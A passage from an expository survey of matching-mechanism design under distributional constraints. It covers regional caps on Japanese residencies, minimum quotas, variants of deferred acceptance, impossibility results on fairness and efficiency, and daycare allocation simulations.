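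Flexible DA would probably place fewer additional doctors in the big cities now than in the simulation. It can add doctors only where a prefecture has room under its cap, and by fiscal 2024 the six urban prefectures had filled 99.4 percent of the places their caps allowed. That figure includes doctors hired after the match, so the match itself may leave more places empty. The other prefectures had filled only 75.3 percent, so flexible DA has more room there to help doctors whom popular hospitals turn away. But some of those doctors would otherwise have gone to less popular hospitals in the same prefecture.

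Whether this matters depends on what the hospital targets are for. Kamada and Kojima assumed that the government cared about the prefecture totals and used the targets only to meet them. That was reasonable when a formula cut every hospital's places in proportion to its size, but it is less certain now because prefectures choose the numbers. 厚生労働省's *都道府県による令和８年度の臨床研修病院の募集定員設定について* (2025) reports that public hospitals' share of the places rose from 21.6 to 22.8 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2026, while university hospitals' share fell from 39.7 to 37.5 percent. If a prefecture sets these numbers to direct doctors to particular hospitals, they are themselves distributional quotas. In the example with ten doctors, a firm limit of five at each hospital would prevent h2 from hiring d9 and d10, so the matching that leaves them without posts would be efficient.

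## Minimum quotas, 2010 to 2017

Even with a cap on the number of doctors in Tokyo, a rural hospital may get none. A minimum quota, or floor, prevents this by making any matching that leaves the hospital short infeasible. The US Army also has floors, because it must staff each of its branches with new officers, and each laboratory at Kyushu University in Japan must take a minimum number of computer science students.

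### Why floors are harder than caps

Deferred acceptance (DA) rejects applicants, which never breaks a cap but can leave a school below its floor. Placing nobody satisfies every cap but is infeasible if any school has a floor.

Even finding a feasible matching can be hard. If each school has only its own floor and capacity and can take any student, a feasible matching exists whenever the number of students lies between the sum of the floors and the sum of the capacities. But Goto, Hashimoto and colleagues showed in *Strategy-proof Matching with Regional Minimum Quotas* that the problem becomes computationally hard when floors apply to regions that can overlap in any way. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Matching with Diversity Constraints to Matching with Regional Quotas* that deciding whether a feasible and stable matching exists is NP-hard when students can belong to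 several types at once.

Because a minimum quota can force a student into a school she rejects, most authors assume that all students and schools find each other acceptable. *Strategyproof Matching with Minimum Quotas* (Fragiadakis, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2015) defends this assumption for cadets, who must serve in some branch, and for public school districts, which must offer every child a seat and often assign children to schools they did not list. *Assignment Mechanisms under Distributional Constraints* (Ashlagi, Saberi and Shameli, 2018) points to incentives as well. If students could declare schools unacceptable, a mechanism that tries to place as many students as possible would give them a reason to shorten their lists.

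### Programmes that can close

*The College Admissions problem with lower and common quotas* (Biró, Fleiner and colleagues, 2010) studies Hungarian university admissions, where a programme can close if it doesn't fill its minimum quota. Because programmes can close, no student has to attend one she rejects, but a stable matching may not exist.

With minimum quotas, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose that college a has two seats and opens only if it fills both, while college b has one seat and ranks student 1 above student 2. Student 1 prefers a to b, student 2 prefers b to a, and both prefer either college to none. If both attend a, student 2 would rather take the empty seat at b, which makes the matching unstable under the definition used here even though her move would close a. If b takes student 2, student 1 has justified envy. If b takes student 1, both students would rather open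 a together. If neither college opens, b could take either student.

Two of these matchings are still efficient: the one with both students at a and the one with student 2 alone at b. An efficient matching exists whenever a feasible one does, because there are only finitely many matchings and a series of Pareto improvements can never return to its starting point.

Biró and his co-authors proved that deciding whether a stable matching exists under minimum quotas is NP-hard, but there is a fast method when no programme has a minimum above two students. *Integer programming methods for special college admissions problems* (2014) reports that Hungary used a heuristic based on the Gale-Shapley algorithm. In *Pareto optimal matchings with lower quotas*, Cechlárová and Fleiner instead used an extension of serial dictatorship to look for efficient matchings of applicants to courses, where a course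 can close if it gets too few applicants.

### One school that must be filled

If schools cannot close, fairness and nonwastefulness can conflict even with two students and three schools. Schools a, b and c have one seat each, and c must fill its seat. Student 1 ranks the schools a, b, c, and student 2 ranks them b, a, c. School a gives priority to student 2, and b gives priority to student 1. One student must attend c and the other can attend a or b, so there are four feasible matchings.

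| Student 1 | Student 2 | Fair | Nonwasteful | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | No, student 2 has justified envy at a | Yes | Yes |
| c | b | No, student 1 has justified envy at b | Yes | Yes |
| b | c | Yes | No, student 1 could move to a | No |
| c | a | Yes | No, student 2 could move to b | No |

Each student has priority at the school that the other likes best. The student who goes to c therefore has justified envy if the other gets her own first choice. The only way to avoid this envy is to give the other student her second choice and leave her first choice empty. Dina and Emil faced the same conflict in a market with more seats.

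With the minimum quota, no fair matching is best for every student, whereas DA produces one when capacities are the only constraint. Student 1 prefers the fair matching that sends student 2 to c, and student 2 prefers the other. No fair matching Pareto-dominates either of them, so a fair mechanism has to favour one of the two students.

### Artificial caps

Organisations often meet floors by lowering the capacities of their schools, branches or hospitals until every floor is certain to be filled, then running DA with these artificial caps. Fragiadakis and Troyan (2017), in *Improving matching under hard distributional constraints*, found this procedure in a 2007 memorandum on assigning graduates of the US Military Academy. The Army calculated a floor and a ceiling for each branch, set caps that guaranteed every floor and ceiling would be met, and then ran its matching algorithm.

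Suppose a district must assign three students to schools A, B and C. Each school has two seats, and C needs at least one student. The district caps every school at one student, so the students have to fill all three schools. Students 1 and 2 rank the schools A, B, C, while student 3 likes C best. Every school ranks student 1 first, student 2 second and student 3 last. Deferred acceptance with these caps assigns student 1 to A, student 2 to B and student 3 to C.

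Student 2 does not need to go to B, because student 3 would have filled C's minimum quota anyway and A's actual capacity leaves a second seat open. Moving student 2 to A would help her and harm nobody.

A cap of two at A and zero at B would have avoided this loss, but it would have hurt students who preferred B. The district must set the caps before it sees the preference lists, so the caps have to guarantee the floor whatever the students want. The loss can be much larger in a bigger market. Fragiadakis, Iwasaki and their co-authors describe 100 students and ten schools, each with 20 seats and a floor of five. Caps of ten put exactly ten students in every school. If everyone likes the same school best, ten of its seats stay empty even though the other schools could spare students.

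Artificial caps remain popular because DA with smaller capacities is still fair and strategy-proof. Fragiadakis and Troyan suspect that Japan's regional caps are also an indirect way to get a minimum number of doctors into rural areas. If so, they argue, the government should state the floors and use a mechanism designed for them. This would be harder in Japan than in the Army, because doctors list only a few hospitals, while the theory assumes they would accept any hospital.

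### Extended-seat deferred acceptance

Fragiadakis and his four co-authors designed two mechanisms that respond to the submitted preferences. Extended-seat DA keeps fairness and accepts some waste.

The mechanism divides each school's seats into regular seats, as many as its floor, and extended seats, which are the rest. If there are *n* students and the floors add up to *P*, at most *n* − *P* students may hold extended seats. At least *P* students must then take regular seats, which fills all of them, so every school meets its floor.

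Students apply to a school's regular seats first, then to its extended seats, then to the next school on their lists. When too many students want extended seats, the schools take turns filling them in a fixed order, as hospitals do under flexible DA, up to a total of *n* − *P*. A district can also guarantee some schools a number of extended seats before the turns begin. Extended-seat DA is group strategy-proof for the same reasons as flexible DA.

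With three students and a minimum quota of one at C, two students may hold extended seats. If student 3 ranks C first, she takes its regular seat, students 1 and 2 take the two extended seats at A, and everyone gets her first choice.

The result is worse if student 3 also ranks the schools A, B, C. She loses to the other two at A and applies to B. Three students now compete for two extended seats. If the district has guaranteed no extended seats in advance, A holds student 1, B holds student 3, and A must reject student 2. Student 2 then displaces student 3 at B, and student 3 goes to C. Student 2 ends up at B although A has an empty seat and B has no floor.

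Fragiadakis and colleagues tolerate some waste of this kind. They argue that a district that grants one request for an empty seat will get others, some of which it must refuse. In this example, student 3 would also like to move, but C needs her. They call a matching strongly wasteful only if the district could grant every such request, including those for seats that earlier moves would free. Extended-seat DA never produces a strongly wasteful matching, but artificial caps can.

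The argument is unconvincing in this example. Moving student 2 to A would harm nobody, and student 3 would have no justified envy because she ranks last at every school, so the new matching would be fair and efficient. Extended-seat DA can therefore produce a matching that another fair matching dominates, even when fairness and efficiency are compatible.

### Multi-stage deferred acceptance

The other mechanism, multi-stage DA, gives up some fairness to avoid waste. It needs a precedence list, which is a single ranking of all students for the whole district. The Army could use its order of merit, and Kyushu University uses grade averages to assign students to laboratories. The mechanism works as follows:

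1. It sets aside enough students from the bottom of the list to fill all the floors, however the others choose.
2. It runs ordinary DA for the others and makes their places final.
3. It recalculates how many students the unfilled floors need and repeats the procedure with the students it set aside.
4. When the remaining students are only just enough to fill the floors, it runs DA for them using only the places that the floors still require.

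If all three students rank the schools A, B, C and the precedence list is 1, 2, 3, the mechanism sets student 3 aside. Students 1 and 2 both get A, and student 3 has to go to C to meet its minimum quota.

Multi-stage DA is always nonwasteful. A student can prefer a school with an empty seat to her own only if she was assigned in the last stage, where her school ends up with exactly its minimum and moving her would violate it. The mechanism is also group strategy-proof, because each stage is ordinary DA and a student's report cannot change which stage she takes part in.

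The drawback is justified envy between students in different stages. In the market with schools a, b and c, if student 1 is first on the precedence list, she is assigned to a and student 2 to c, although a ranks student 2 higher. Fragiadakis and colleagues use a weaker form of fairness that counts a student's envy only if she ranks above the other student both at the school and on the precedence list. They proved that no nonwasteful mechanism can guarantee a stronger condition on the scale from this form to full fairness.

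Nonwastefulness does not make the mechanism efficient, since without floors it is simply DA.

SD can also respect floors if it restricts later students' choices once every remaining student is needed to fill the floors. But it does not take school priorities into account. With 15 students and ten schools, each with two seats and a floor of one, multi-stage DA needs to set aside only four students, because the other eleven must fill at least six schools. At most four students can have justified envy, compared with at least 13 in the worst case under SD. SD can do better for particular preferences, however. In one example with four students, it leaves one student with justified envy, while multi-stage DA leaves two.

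### Dynamic quotas

In 2017, Fragiadakis and Troyan proposed a more direct fix for artificial caps. Their mechanism, dynamic quotas DA, first runs DA with the real capacities. If the outcome meets every floor, the mechanism stops. Otherwise it removes one seat from one school, which may have to reject a student. A rejected student applies to the next school on her list, which may reject someone else to admit her, and so on until the rejections end. The mechanism then checks the floors again and removes another seat if necessary. The district fixes the order of the cuts in advance, and making all of them would leave artificial caps that guarantee every floor is met.

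In the example where student 3 wants C, the first run of DA meets the minimum quota, so A keeps both its seats. For any set of artificial caps, a dynamic quotas mechanism that ends with those caps is at least as good for every student as imposing them from the start, and better for someone under some preferences, because it never cuts more seats than the artificial caps do and cutting a seat cannot help any student.

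The argument requires an extra step when schools have separate floors and ceilings for each type of student. Lowering only one type's ceiling can free a seat for a student of another type, so that student may be worse off when the ceiling is higher. Fragiadakis and Troyan therefore also lower the school's total capacity by one seat.

It is less obvious that the mechanism is strategy-proof, because students' reports affect the number of cuts. A student who prolongs the procedure only reduces the number of seats. Ending it early doesn't help her either. Suppose every floor is full except for one place at her second choice. She could stop the cuts immediately by listing that school first, but she doesn't need to, because the place stays open until somebody applies for it. If she applies to her first choice and loses her seat there before anyone has taken the place, she can still take it. If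 someone else takes it while she holds a seat at her first choice, the procedure ends and she keeps that seat.

The final matching is one that DA would produce with some set of capacities, so it is fair among students of the same type, and among all students if the model has only one type. It can still be wasteful. For example, if all three students rank the schools A, B, C and the final caps are one at each school, C gets a student only after A and B have each lost a seat. Student 2 then ends up at B, as she does with artificial caps.

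In both versions of the example, every mechanism places student 1 at A and student 3 at C. Only student 2's school differs.

| Mechanism | Student 2's school if student 3 wants C | Student 2's school if all rank A, B, C | Always fair, with one type | Always nonwasteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA with artificial caps | B | B | Yes | No |
| Extended-seat DA | A | B | Yes | No |
| Multi-stage DA | A | A | No | Yes |
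| Dynamic quotas DA | A | B | Yes | No |

All four mechanisms are strategy-proof. A mechanism that always finds an undominated matching among the fair ones would fix student 2's problem, but Fragiadakis and Troyan note that it could not be strategy-proof, by Ehlers and his co-authors' theorem on hard floors and ceilings.

Districts can also apply dynamic quotas to serial dictatorship or the Boston mechanism, with the same guarantee that no student does worse than under the corresponding artificial caps. Top trading cycles has no such guarantee, because an extra seat can change the trades and leave someone worse off.

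### How large the gains are in simulations

Fragiadakis, Iwasaki and their co-authors simulated a market with 400 students and 50 schools of 15 seats each. They varied every school's minimum quota from one to seven and compared the new mechanisms with artificial caps of eight students per school. In one setting with a minimum quota of three, multi-stage DA gave about 40 percent of students their first choice, 65 percent one of their top two choices and 75 percent one of their top three. Both new mechanisms placed more students in their top choices than artificial caps did, regardless of how many top choices were counted.

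Extended-seat DA also left fewer students wanting an empty seat than artificial caps did. With a few very popular schools, its advantage was large when floors were low and small when floors were high, since high floors leave few seats to assign flexibly. Multi-stage DA produced much less justified envy than SD on average. For floors of one, Fragiadakis and colleagues put the worst case at seven students with justified envy under multi-stage DA and 385 under SD. The figure of seven looks too low, because by their own rule the mechanism would set aside 24 students in this market, and all 24 could have justified envy if the others filled the popular schools. That would still be far fewer students than under SD.

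In *Supplement to "Improving matching under hard distributional constraints"* (2017), Fragiadakis and Troyan simulated a market based on kindergarten admissions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 750 students, a third of them from poorer families, and 12 schools with minimum and maximum quotas for each group. With unrelated preferences and fairly tight limits, artificial caps gave an average of about 620 students their first choice over 150 runs. A variant of dynamic quotas, in which the cuts depend on which minimums are still unfilled, raised this number to about 700.

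The variant is not strategy-proof, although the incentive to misreport becomes very small in large markets. It can also leave some students worse off than artificial caps would. The strategy-proof version gave results between those of the variant and artificial caps. The gains shrank as students' preferences became more similar, because the mechanisms then had to make more of the cuts that artificial caps make from the start.

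Yahiro, Zhang and colleagues later used a similar series of cuts to limit how unequal enrolment can be across schools (*Strategyproof and Fair Matching Mechanism for Ratio Constraints*, 2018). Their mechanism is fair and strategy-proof, and in their experiments it was better for students and less wasteful than extended-seat DA.

All these mechanisms guarantee that every floor will be met only if students accept whatever place they get. Fragiadakis and his four co-authors therefore also ran simulations in which students could leave for an outside option. Extended-seat DA then filled about as many required places as artificial caps did, and left fewer students unassigned. Multi-stage DA left even fewer students unassigned, but more required places empty. Ordinary DA left the fewest students unassigned and the most required places empty.

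## How much efficiency fairness permits under general constraints, 2014 to 2026

Flexible DA handles regional caps and extended-seat DA handles minimum quotas, and each has its own proof. Since 2014, economists and computer scientists have looked for results that cover many kinds of quota at once. They sort constraints into classes and work out how efficient a fair and strategy-proof mechanism can be for each class. Such a mechanism can guarantee less efficiency for wider classes.

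### Three classes of constraints

This research usually describes a matching by the number of students at each college. With *m* colleges, these numbers form a vector ν = (ν₁, …, νₘ), and a constraint is a set *F* of permitted vectors.

In the narrowest class, the only constraints are capacities. A vector ν is in *F* if νᵢ ≤ qᵢ for every college *i*, where qᵢ is the college's number of seats. For two colleges with one seat each, *F* contains (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

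The widest class contains all hereditary constraints. If *F* contains a vector, it also contains every smaller one.

Hereditary M-natural-convex sets lie between these two classes. They are the hereditary constraints with an exchange property. For any two permitted vectors ν and ν′, and any college *i* with more students in ν than in ν′, it must be possible to remove one student from *i* in ν and add one to *i* in ν′ so that both vectors stay permitted. This may require the opposite change at one college *j* that has more students in ν′ than in ν. In symbols, ν − eᵢ + eⱼ and ν′ + eᵢ − eⱼ must both be in *F*, where eᵢ is one student at *i*, and eⱼ is either one student at such a college *j* or zero.

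A joint cap of one student on two colleges permits the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This set has the exchange property. For example, the adjustments turn (1, 0) and (0, 1) into each other. But no pair of capacities could express this cap, because it allows a student at either college but not at both.

In the example of Fumi and Goro, each cap has the exchange property by itself, but the two together do not. Tokyo could train at most one doctor and the country at most one obstetrician. If the programmes are surgery in Tokyo, obstetrics in Tokyo and obstetrics in Osaka, the caps permit both (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Moving the surgeon from the first vector to the second turns the second into (1, 1, 0), which has one doctor too many for Tokyo. Moving Tokyo's obstetrician the other way at the same time would fix that, but the first vector would become (0, 1, 1), which has one obstetrician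 too many. *Designing Matching Mechanisms under Constraints* (Kojima, Tamura and Yokoo, 2014) gives an abstract example with the same structure.

In a hereditary M-natural-convex set, all the vectors with no room for another doctor have the same total, so unequal totals are a quick sign that a set lacks this property. In the example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are both full, but the first has two doctors and the second has one.

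The middle class of constraints is still large. It includes separate regional caps and, after some reformulation, many minimum quotas and diversity requirements. It also includes limits on how far enrolment may depart from an ideal distribution, an application Kojima and his co-authors introduced.

### Generalized deferred acceptance

Generalized DA works for the whole middle class of constraints. Kojima and colleagues treat the colleges as one organisation that chooses among student-college pairs. In a simple version, each pair has its own positive weight. The weights must follow each college's ranking, so a college's first-ranked student has a larger weight there than its second-ranked student. The designer can freely choose how weights compare across colleges.

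In each round, every student applies to her favourite college among those that have not rejected her. The organisation provisionally accepts the feasible set of applications with the greatest total weight and rejects the others. The procedure ends after a round with no rejections. If college capacities are the only constraints, this is ordinary DA.

Under the exchange property, the organisation responds to a new application by rejecting it, accepting it without other changes, or accepting it and rejecting one earlier application. As under flexible DA, a new application therefore never reduces the number of acceptances or leads the organisation to accept one it had rejected. Under the caps on Tokyo and obstetrics, by contrast, accepting an obstetrician in Tokyo could require rejecting both a surgeon there and an obstetrician in Osaka.

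Under these conditions, earlier theorems by John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom imply that generalized DA is strategy-proof for students. They also imply that every student does at least as well as in any other matching that is stable in their sense, meaning that no student prefers a place that the organisation would accept her for. Stable matchings in this sense are always fair. Kojima and his co-authors showed that the algorithm's running time grows only with the square of the number of possible pairs. To get these guarantees, a designer needs to check only that the constraint has the exchange property and that the weights are suitable.

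A fair matching can still leave empty a seat that a student would prefer. Suppose North and South share a cap of one student. Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South, but North ranks Ben first and South ranks Ana first. The organisation assigns weights of 4 to Ben at North, 3 to Ana at North, 2 to Ana at South and 1 to Ben at South. Both students apply to their first choices, and the organisation keeps Ana because her weight is higher. Ben then applies to North and displaces her. Ana applies to South, but her weight there is too small to displace Ben. Ben ends up at North, although he prefers South, which is empty, and the cap would allow him to move.

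### A scale of efficiency demands

Cho and colleagues rank six efficiency requirements from strongest to weakest, starting with Pareto efficiency and then nonwastefulness. Like nonwastefulness, the other four concern students who could move to a college they prefer without anyone else moving, but each lets the authority refuse more of these moves than the one before.

- **Cut-off nonwastefulness:** The authority may refuse a student if someone with higher priority also wants the college but could not feasibly move there.
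- **Weak nonwastefulness:** The authority must grant a request only if the student could take the new seat while still counting at her old college, as in Kamada and Kojima's weak stability.
- **No vacant college:** The authority must grant a request only if the student has no place and the college has no students.
- **No empty matching:** The authority must grant a request only if nobody has a place anywhere.

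Under hereditary constraints, each requirement implies the next. Ben's request to move from North to South shows how they differ. The existing matching is wasteful because he could move. It is cut-off nonwasteful because Ana also wants South, outranks him there and could not join it while he holds North. If Ana wanted only North, generalized DA would still place Ben at North, but the authority would no longer have this reason to refuse his move, so the matching would not be cut-off nonwasteful. It would still be weakly nonwasteful, because counting Ben at both colleges would exceed the cap.

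The table shows which requirements a mechanism can guarantee if it is also fair.

| Efficiency requirement | Capacities only | Hereditary M-natural-convex | All hereditary constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | No | No | No |
| Nonwastefulness | Yes | No | No |
| Cut-off nonwastefulness | Yes | Only without strategy-proofness | Only without strategy-proofness |
| Weak nonwastefulness | Yes | Yes | Only without strategy-proofness |
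| No vacant college | Yes | Yes | Only without strategy-proofness |
| No empty matching | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that a fair and strategy-proof mechanism can always meet the requirement. "No" means that in some markets no fair matching meets it, so a mechanism would fail there even if it were given everyone's true preferences. In the remaining cases, a fair matching that meets the requirement always exists, but no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose one.

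### Why truthfulness rules out cut-off nonwastefulness

The impossibility for M-natural-convex constraints can be proved using only Ana, Ben and their joint cap of one. North still ranks Ben first, and South ranks Ana first. Suppose some mechanism is fair, strategy-proof and cut-off nonwasteful, and consider three sets of preferences.

| | Ana's acceptable colleges, best first | Ben's acceptable colleges, best first | Matchings that are fair and cut-off nonwasteful |
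|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | North, South | South | Ana at North |
| Case 2 | North | South, North | Ben at South |
| Case 3 | North | South | Ana at North, or Ben at South |

In case 1, the mechanism cannot place Ben at South, because Ana would then have justified envy of him. It also cannot place Ana at South, because she would want to move to North, and there would be no reason to refuse her since Ben does not want North. Placing nobody fails for the same reason. The mechanism must therefore place Ana at North. Case 2 is symmetric, so the mechanism must place Ben at South.

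In case 3, the cap prevents the mechanism from placing both students, and cut-off nonwastefulness requires it to place at least one. If it places Ana, Ben can add North to the bottom of his list. The reports then match case 2, and he gets South. If it places Ben, Ana can add South to the bottom of her list. The reports then match case 1, and she gets North. Either way, one student can gain by lying, so no such mechanism exists.

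The argument resembles the one Kamada and Kojima used for stable matchings under a regional cap, but its conclusion is stronger. Stable matchings may not exist in such markets, whereas Aziz, Baychkov and Biró showed in 2022 that a fair and cut-off nonwasteful matching exists under every hereditary constraint. The only obstacle here is therefore the need to learn the students' preferences. Generalized DA avoids this obstacle by accepting more waste. With the weights above, it places Ana in case 3. If Ben adds North to his list, he gets North, which he does not want.

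### What remains under every hereditary constraint

Without the exchange property, fairness and strategy-proofness together permit very little efficiency. Cho and his co-authors proved that a mechanism with both properties cannot always avoid leaving a student unmatched when she wants a college that has no students and could admit her.

The proof uses an example with two students and four colleges. Either colleges a and b may take one student each, or c and d may, but not both pairs. Colleges a and b rank student 1 first, while c and d rank student 2 first. If student 1 wants only b and student 2 wants only a, the mechanism must place both. The proof then changes one student's list at a time. At each step, strategy-proofness forces the mechanism to keep using a and b, since otherwise a student could gain by submitting a different list. Eventually student 1 lists c and then a, while student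 2 lists only d. The mechanism must put student 1 at a and leave student 2 without a place. But if student 1 removes college a from her list, the only permissible outcome places her at c and student 2 at d, so she gets her first choice by lying.

The weakest requirement can be met, but the mechanism that Cho and colleagues use to prove this would be useless in practice because it places at most one student in the whole market. Adding that limit gives the constraint the exchange property, and the mechanism then runs generalized DA. Artificial caps usually place more people and are also fair and strategy-proof, but they do not always meet the weakest requirement. For example, suppose North and South share one seat and the authority gives it to South. If Ana is the only applicant and wants only North, she remains unmatched.

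These impossibility results concern guarantees for all preferences. For particular preferences, a fair and nonwasteful matching may still exist, and an authority might hope to use it. However, Cho and his co-authors report that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even when the only quotas are caps on separate regions.

More flexible constraints allow more matchings, which should help students, but they can also remove the guarantees that a fair and strategy-proof mechanism provides. Cho and colleagues relax fairness in response, letting each student have justified envy toward at most *k* others.

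### Adaptive deferred acceptance

If the authority gives up strict fairness, it can avoid waste under every hereditary constraint. Serial dictatorship avoids waste but ignores the colleges' priorities. *Designing Matching Mechanisms under General Distributional Constraints* (Goto, Kojima and colleagues, 2015) develops Adaptive DA, which takes priorities into account as long as the joint constraints allow it.

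The mechanism uses a master list, which ranks all students, like the precedence list in multi-stage DA. It runs ordinary DA for the first student, then for the first two, and so on. At first it considers only each school's own capacity. It stops adding students when some school still has a free seat but cannot take another student because of the joint constraint. It then finalizes all current assignments, closes that school and starts again with the remaining students.

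Suppose there are six students and four schools, A to D, with two seats each. At most three students in total may attend each of the pairs A and B, C and D, A and C, and B and D. The schools can therefore fill up in only two ways, (2, 1, 1, 2) or (1, 2, 2, 1). Both place all six students, but the exchange property still fails. Every student ranks the schools A, B, C, D. Every school ranks the students from 6 down to 1, and the master list ranks them from 1 to 6.

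Students 1 and 2 both get A at first. When student 3 arrives, she has priority over both, so student 1 has to move to B. School B still has a seat, but A and B have reached their joint limit, so the mechanism makes these three assignments final. Student 4 then takes C, which closes, and students 5 and 6 get D.

| Mechanism | A | B | C | D | Students with justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
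| Serial dictatorship | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Adaptive DA | 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| DA with artificial caps of 1, 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 1 | None |

For these preferences the artificial caps work best, because their outcome is both fair and efficient. But the authority has to choose the caps in advance. In another of Goto's examples with the same schools, two students like A best, one likes B, one likes C and two like D. Adaptive DA gives all six their first choices, without any justified envy. The same artificial caps deny two students their first choices.

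Adaptive DA is nonwasteful, and no other matching makes every student strictly better off. Its outcome can still be Pareto inefficient, because the mechanism reduces to ordinary DA when only capacities bind. Goto and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof mechanism dominates it, extending a theorem that Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth had proved for ordinary DA. They also showed that any matching that dominates its outcome creates justified envy between two students who had none toward each other before.

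Adaptive DA is also strategy-proof. A student cannot gain by ending a stage early, just as she cannot gain by ending the cuts early under dynamic quotas DA. Goto and his co-authors proved this by tracing the chain of applications and rejections that a false preference list triggers.

If serial dictatorship produces a fair matching, so does adaptive DA, and the largest possible number of students with justified envy is never higher under adaptive DA than under serial dictatorship. For particular preferences, however, adaptive DA can leave more students with justified envy. In one example with five students, it leaves three with justified envy, while serial dictatorship leaves one.

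Simulations suggest that such cases are unusual. Goto and his co-authors modelled 512 students and 64 schools in eight regions, with a minimum of 32 students per region. To use a mechanism designed for hereditary constraints, they treated a partial assignment as feasible if the remaining students could still fill every minimum, which requires students to accept any school. Under adaptive DA, fewer than 10 percent of students had justified envy, however similar their preferences were, while the share under serial dictatorship rose quickly as preferences became more similar. Students did about equally well under the two mechanisms. A version of generalized DA was completely fair, but when preferences were fairly similar, more than 60 percent of students wanted an empty seat that they could feasibly have taken. The share was over 90 percent under artificial caps.

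### Multi-stage generalized deferred acceptance

Adaptive DA works poorly if a region's cap matters more than the capacities of its colleges. *Multi-Stage Generalized Deferred Acceptance Mechanism* (Kimura, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with six students and two regions, each with three colleges. Each region may take at most three students, and any one of its colleges may take all three. One college in each region is rural, and the four non-rural colleges together may take at most four students. The regional caps alone have the exchange property, but adding the limit on non-rural colleges removes it.

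All students have the same preferences, with college 1 first and the rural colleges last. All colleges rank student 6 first and student 1 last, again the reverse of the master list. Under adaptive DA, students 1, 2 and 3 get college 1, because it has room for all three. By the time student 4 arrives, the region is full and the first three students' places are final. No student has had to compete on priority, so the outcome is the same as under serial dictatorship, and students 4, 5 and 6 have justified envy.

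Multi-stage generalized DA instead assigns students in batches. It chooses a batch size *d* such that the constraint has the exchange property when limited to vectors with at most *d* students. It then assigns the next *d* students on the master list by generalized DA, makes their places final, and repeats the calculation for the others. In the example, the limit on non-rural colleges cannot affect the first four students, so *d* is 4. If the weights follow the colleges' common ranking, students 2, 3 and 4 get college 1, and student 1 has to go to the other region. Students 5 and 6 then get that region's rural college, and only they have justified envy.

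Setting *d* to 1 always works, but it makes the mechanism a serial dictatorship. A larger *d* lets more students compete on priority. The mechanism is strategy-proof for the same reason that multi-stage DA is, and a student can have justified envy only toward someone higher on the master list.

| Strategy-proof mechanism | Constraints | Always fair | Strongest efficiency guarantee on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
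| Generalized DA | Hereditary M-natural-convex | Yes | Weak nonwastefulness |
| DA with artificial caps | Hereditary | Yes | None |
| Multi-stage generalized DA | Hereditary | No | Weak nonwastefulness |
| Adaptive DA | Hereditary | No | Nonwastefulness |
| Serial dictatorship | Hereditary | No | Pareto efficiency |

In simulations with 1,000 students, 20 capped regions and a limit on non-rural colleges, about 80 percent of students had no justified envy under the multi-stage mechanism, compared with 11 to 17 percent under adaptive DA and serial dictatorship. In a second market, where either the east or the west of the country could take 100 extra students, the figures were 46 percent and 11 to 21 percent. Students' average ranks were very close under all three mechanisms. Kimura and colleagues had the colleges rank students at random, which makes a common master list especially unfair. Where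 colleges largely agree about applicants, a suitable master list would cause less envy, and the multi-stage mechanism's advantage would probably be smaller.

### The fair matching that is best for every student

Under joint caps, there may also be no fair matching that is best for everyone. If Ana accepts only North and Ben accepts only South, placing either one alone is fair, but each prefers to be the one placed.

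Kamada and Kojima found that this conflict disappears if each school has its own hereditary constraint and no constraint links different schools. The constraints can depend on who the students are as well as how many there are. A school might have a budget that some students use more of than others, or a rule against admitting a bully together with the victim. Under any such constraints, there is one fair matching that every student likes at least as well as any other fair matching. If even one school has a constraint that is not hereditary, such as a minimum quota, then for some preferences and some capacities at the other schools, no fair matching is best for every student.

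The following procedure finds the best fair matching. Every school starts with a cutoff so low that all students meet it. Each student asks for her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she meets. If a school cannot feasibly take everyone who asks for it, it raises its cutoff by one place in its priority order, and the students choose again. The procedure ends when every school can take all the students who ask for it.

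Suppose one school has a budget of 20 and ten applicants. Those in odd positions in its priority order cost 3 each, and those in even positions cost 4. Admitting all ten would cost 35, so the cutoff has to rise. The top six cost 21, which is still over budget, but the top five cost 17, so the procedure stops there. This is the best fair matching, but it is wasteful because the school could admit the seventh applicant with the remaining 3, though the sixth would then have justified envy.

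The procedure works because it never raises a school's cutoff above the lowest-priority student the school admits in any given fair matching. Suppose one school's cutoff has reached that level and no other school's has passed it. Every other school open to a student in the fair matching is then still open to that student, so everyone who asks for this school also attends it in the fair matching. The group attending it in the fair matching is feasible and the constraint is hereditary, so the group asking for it is feasible too, and the procedure does not raise the cutoff further. The final cutoffs are therefore at least as low as those of any other fair matching, and every student has at least as much choice.

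The mechanism is not strategy-proof in general. Kamada and Kojima showed that no fair mechanism with a mild efficiency property is strategy-proof unless the constraints are ordinary capacities. However, no student can gain just by dropping schools from the bottom of her list, and manipulation becomes difficult in large markets. If all schools use the same priority order, the mechanism is strategy-proof.

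### How much fairness costs in daycare

Yamagata's daycare system has such a common order. In 2018 the city had 1,437 applicants for 93 centres, and families listed between four and five centres on average. Kamada and Kojima compared fixed seats with flexible ones. They also compared the best fair matching under flexible staffing with two alternatives. One was the city's actual allocation, which fixed the seats for each age group and then ran serial dictatorship within each group. The other was serial dictatorship with flexible staffing, which is efficient.

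| Alternative in Yamagata | Children better off in the best fair matching | Children better off in the alternative | Applicants with justified envy in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual allocation | 16.6% | 5.0% | 33.1% |
| Serial dictatorship with flexible staffing | 0% | 3.5% | 9.0% |

The fair matching also left over 60 percent fewer children without a place than the actual allocation. In Bunkyo, 25.3 percent of children did better under the fair matching and 13.6 percent did worse. The actual allocation there left 40.8 percent of applicants with justified envy. In both cities, children overall gained more from letting centres move teachers between age groups than they lost from removing all justified envy.

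The second row of the table shows more directly how much efficiency is lost to fairness. An efficient mechanism with the same staffing rule would have helped about 50 of the 1,437 children without harming any others, and placed about 14 more children. Kamada and Kojima calculated that the constraints alone could allow up to 657 children to go without places that were available, but with the actual preferences and priorities the number was at most about 25.

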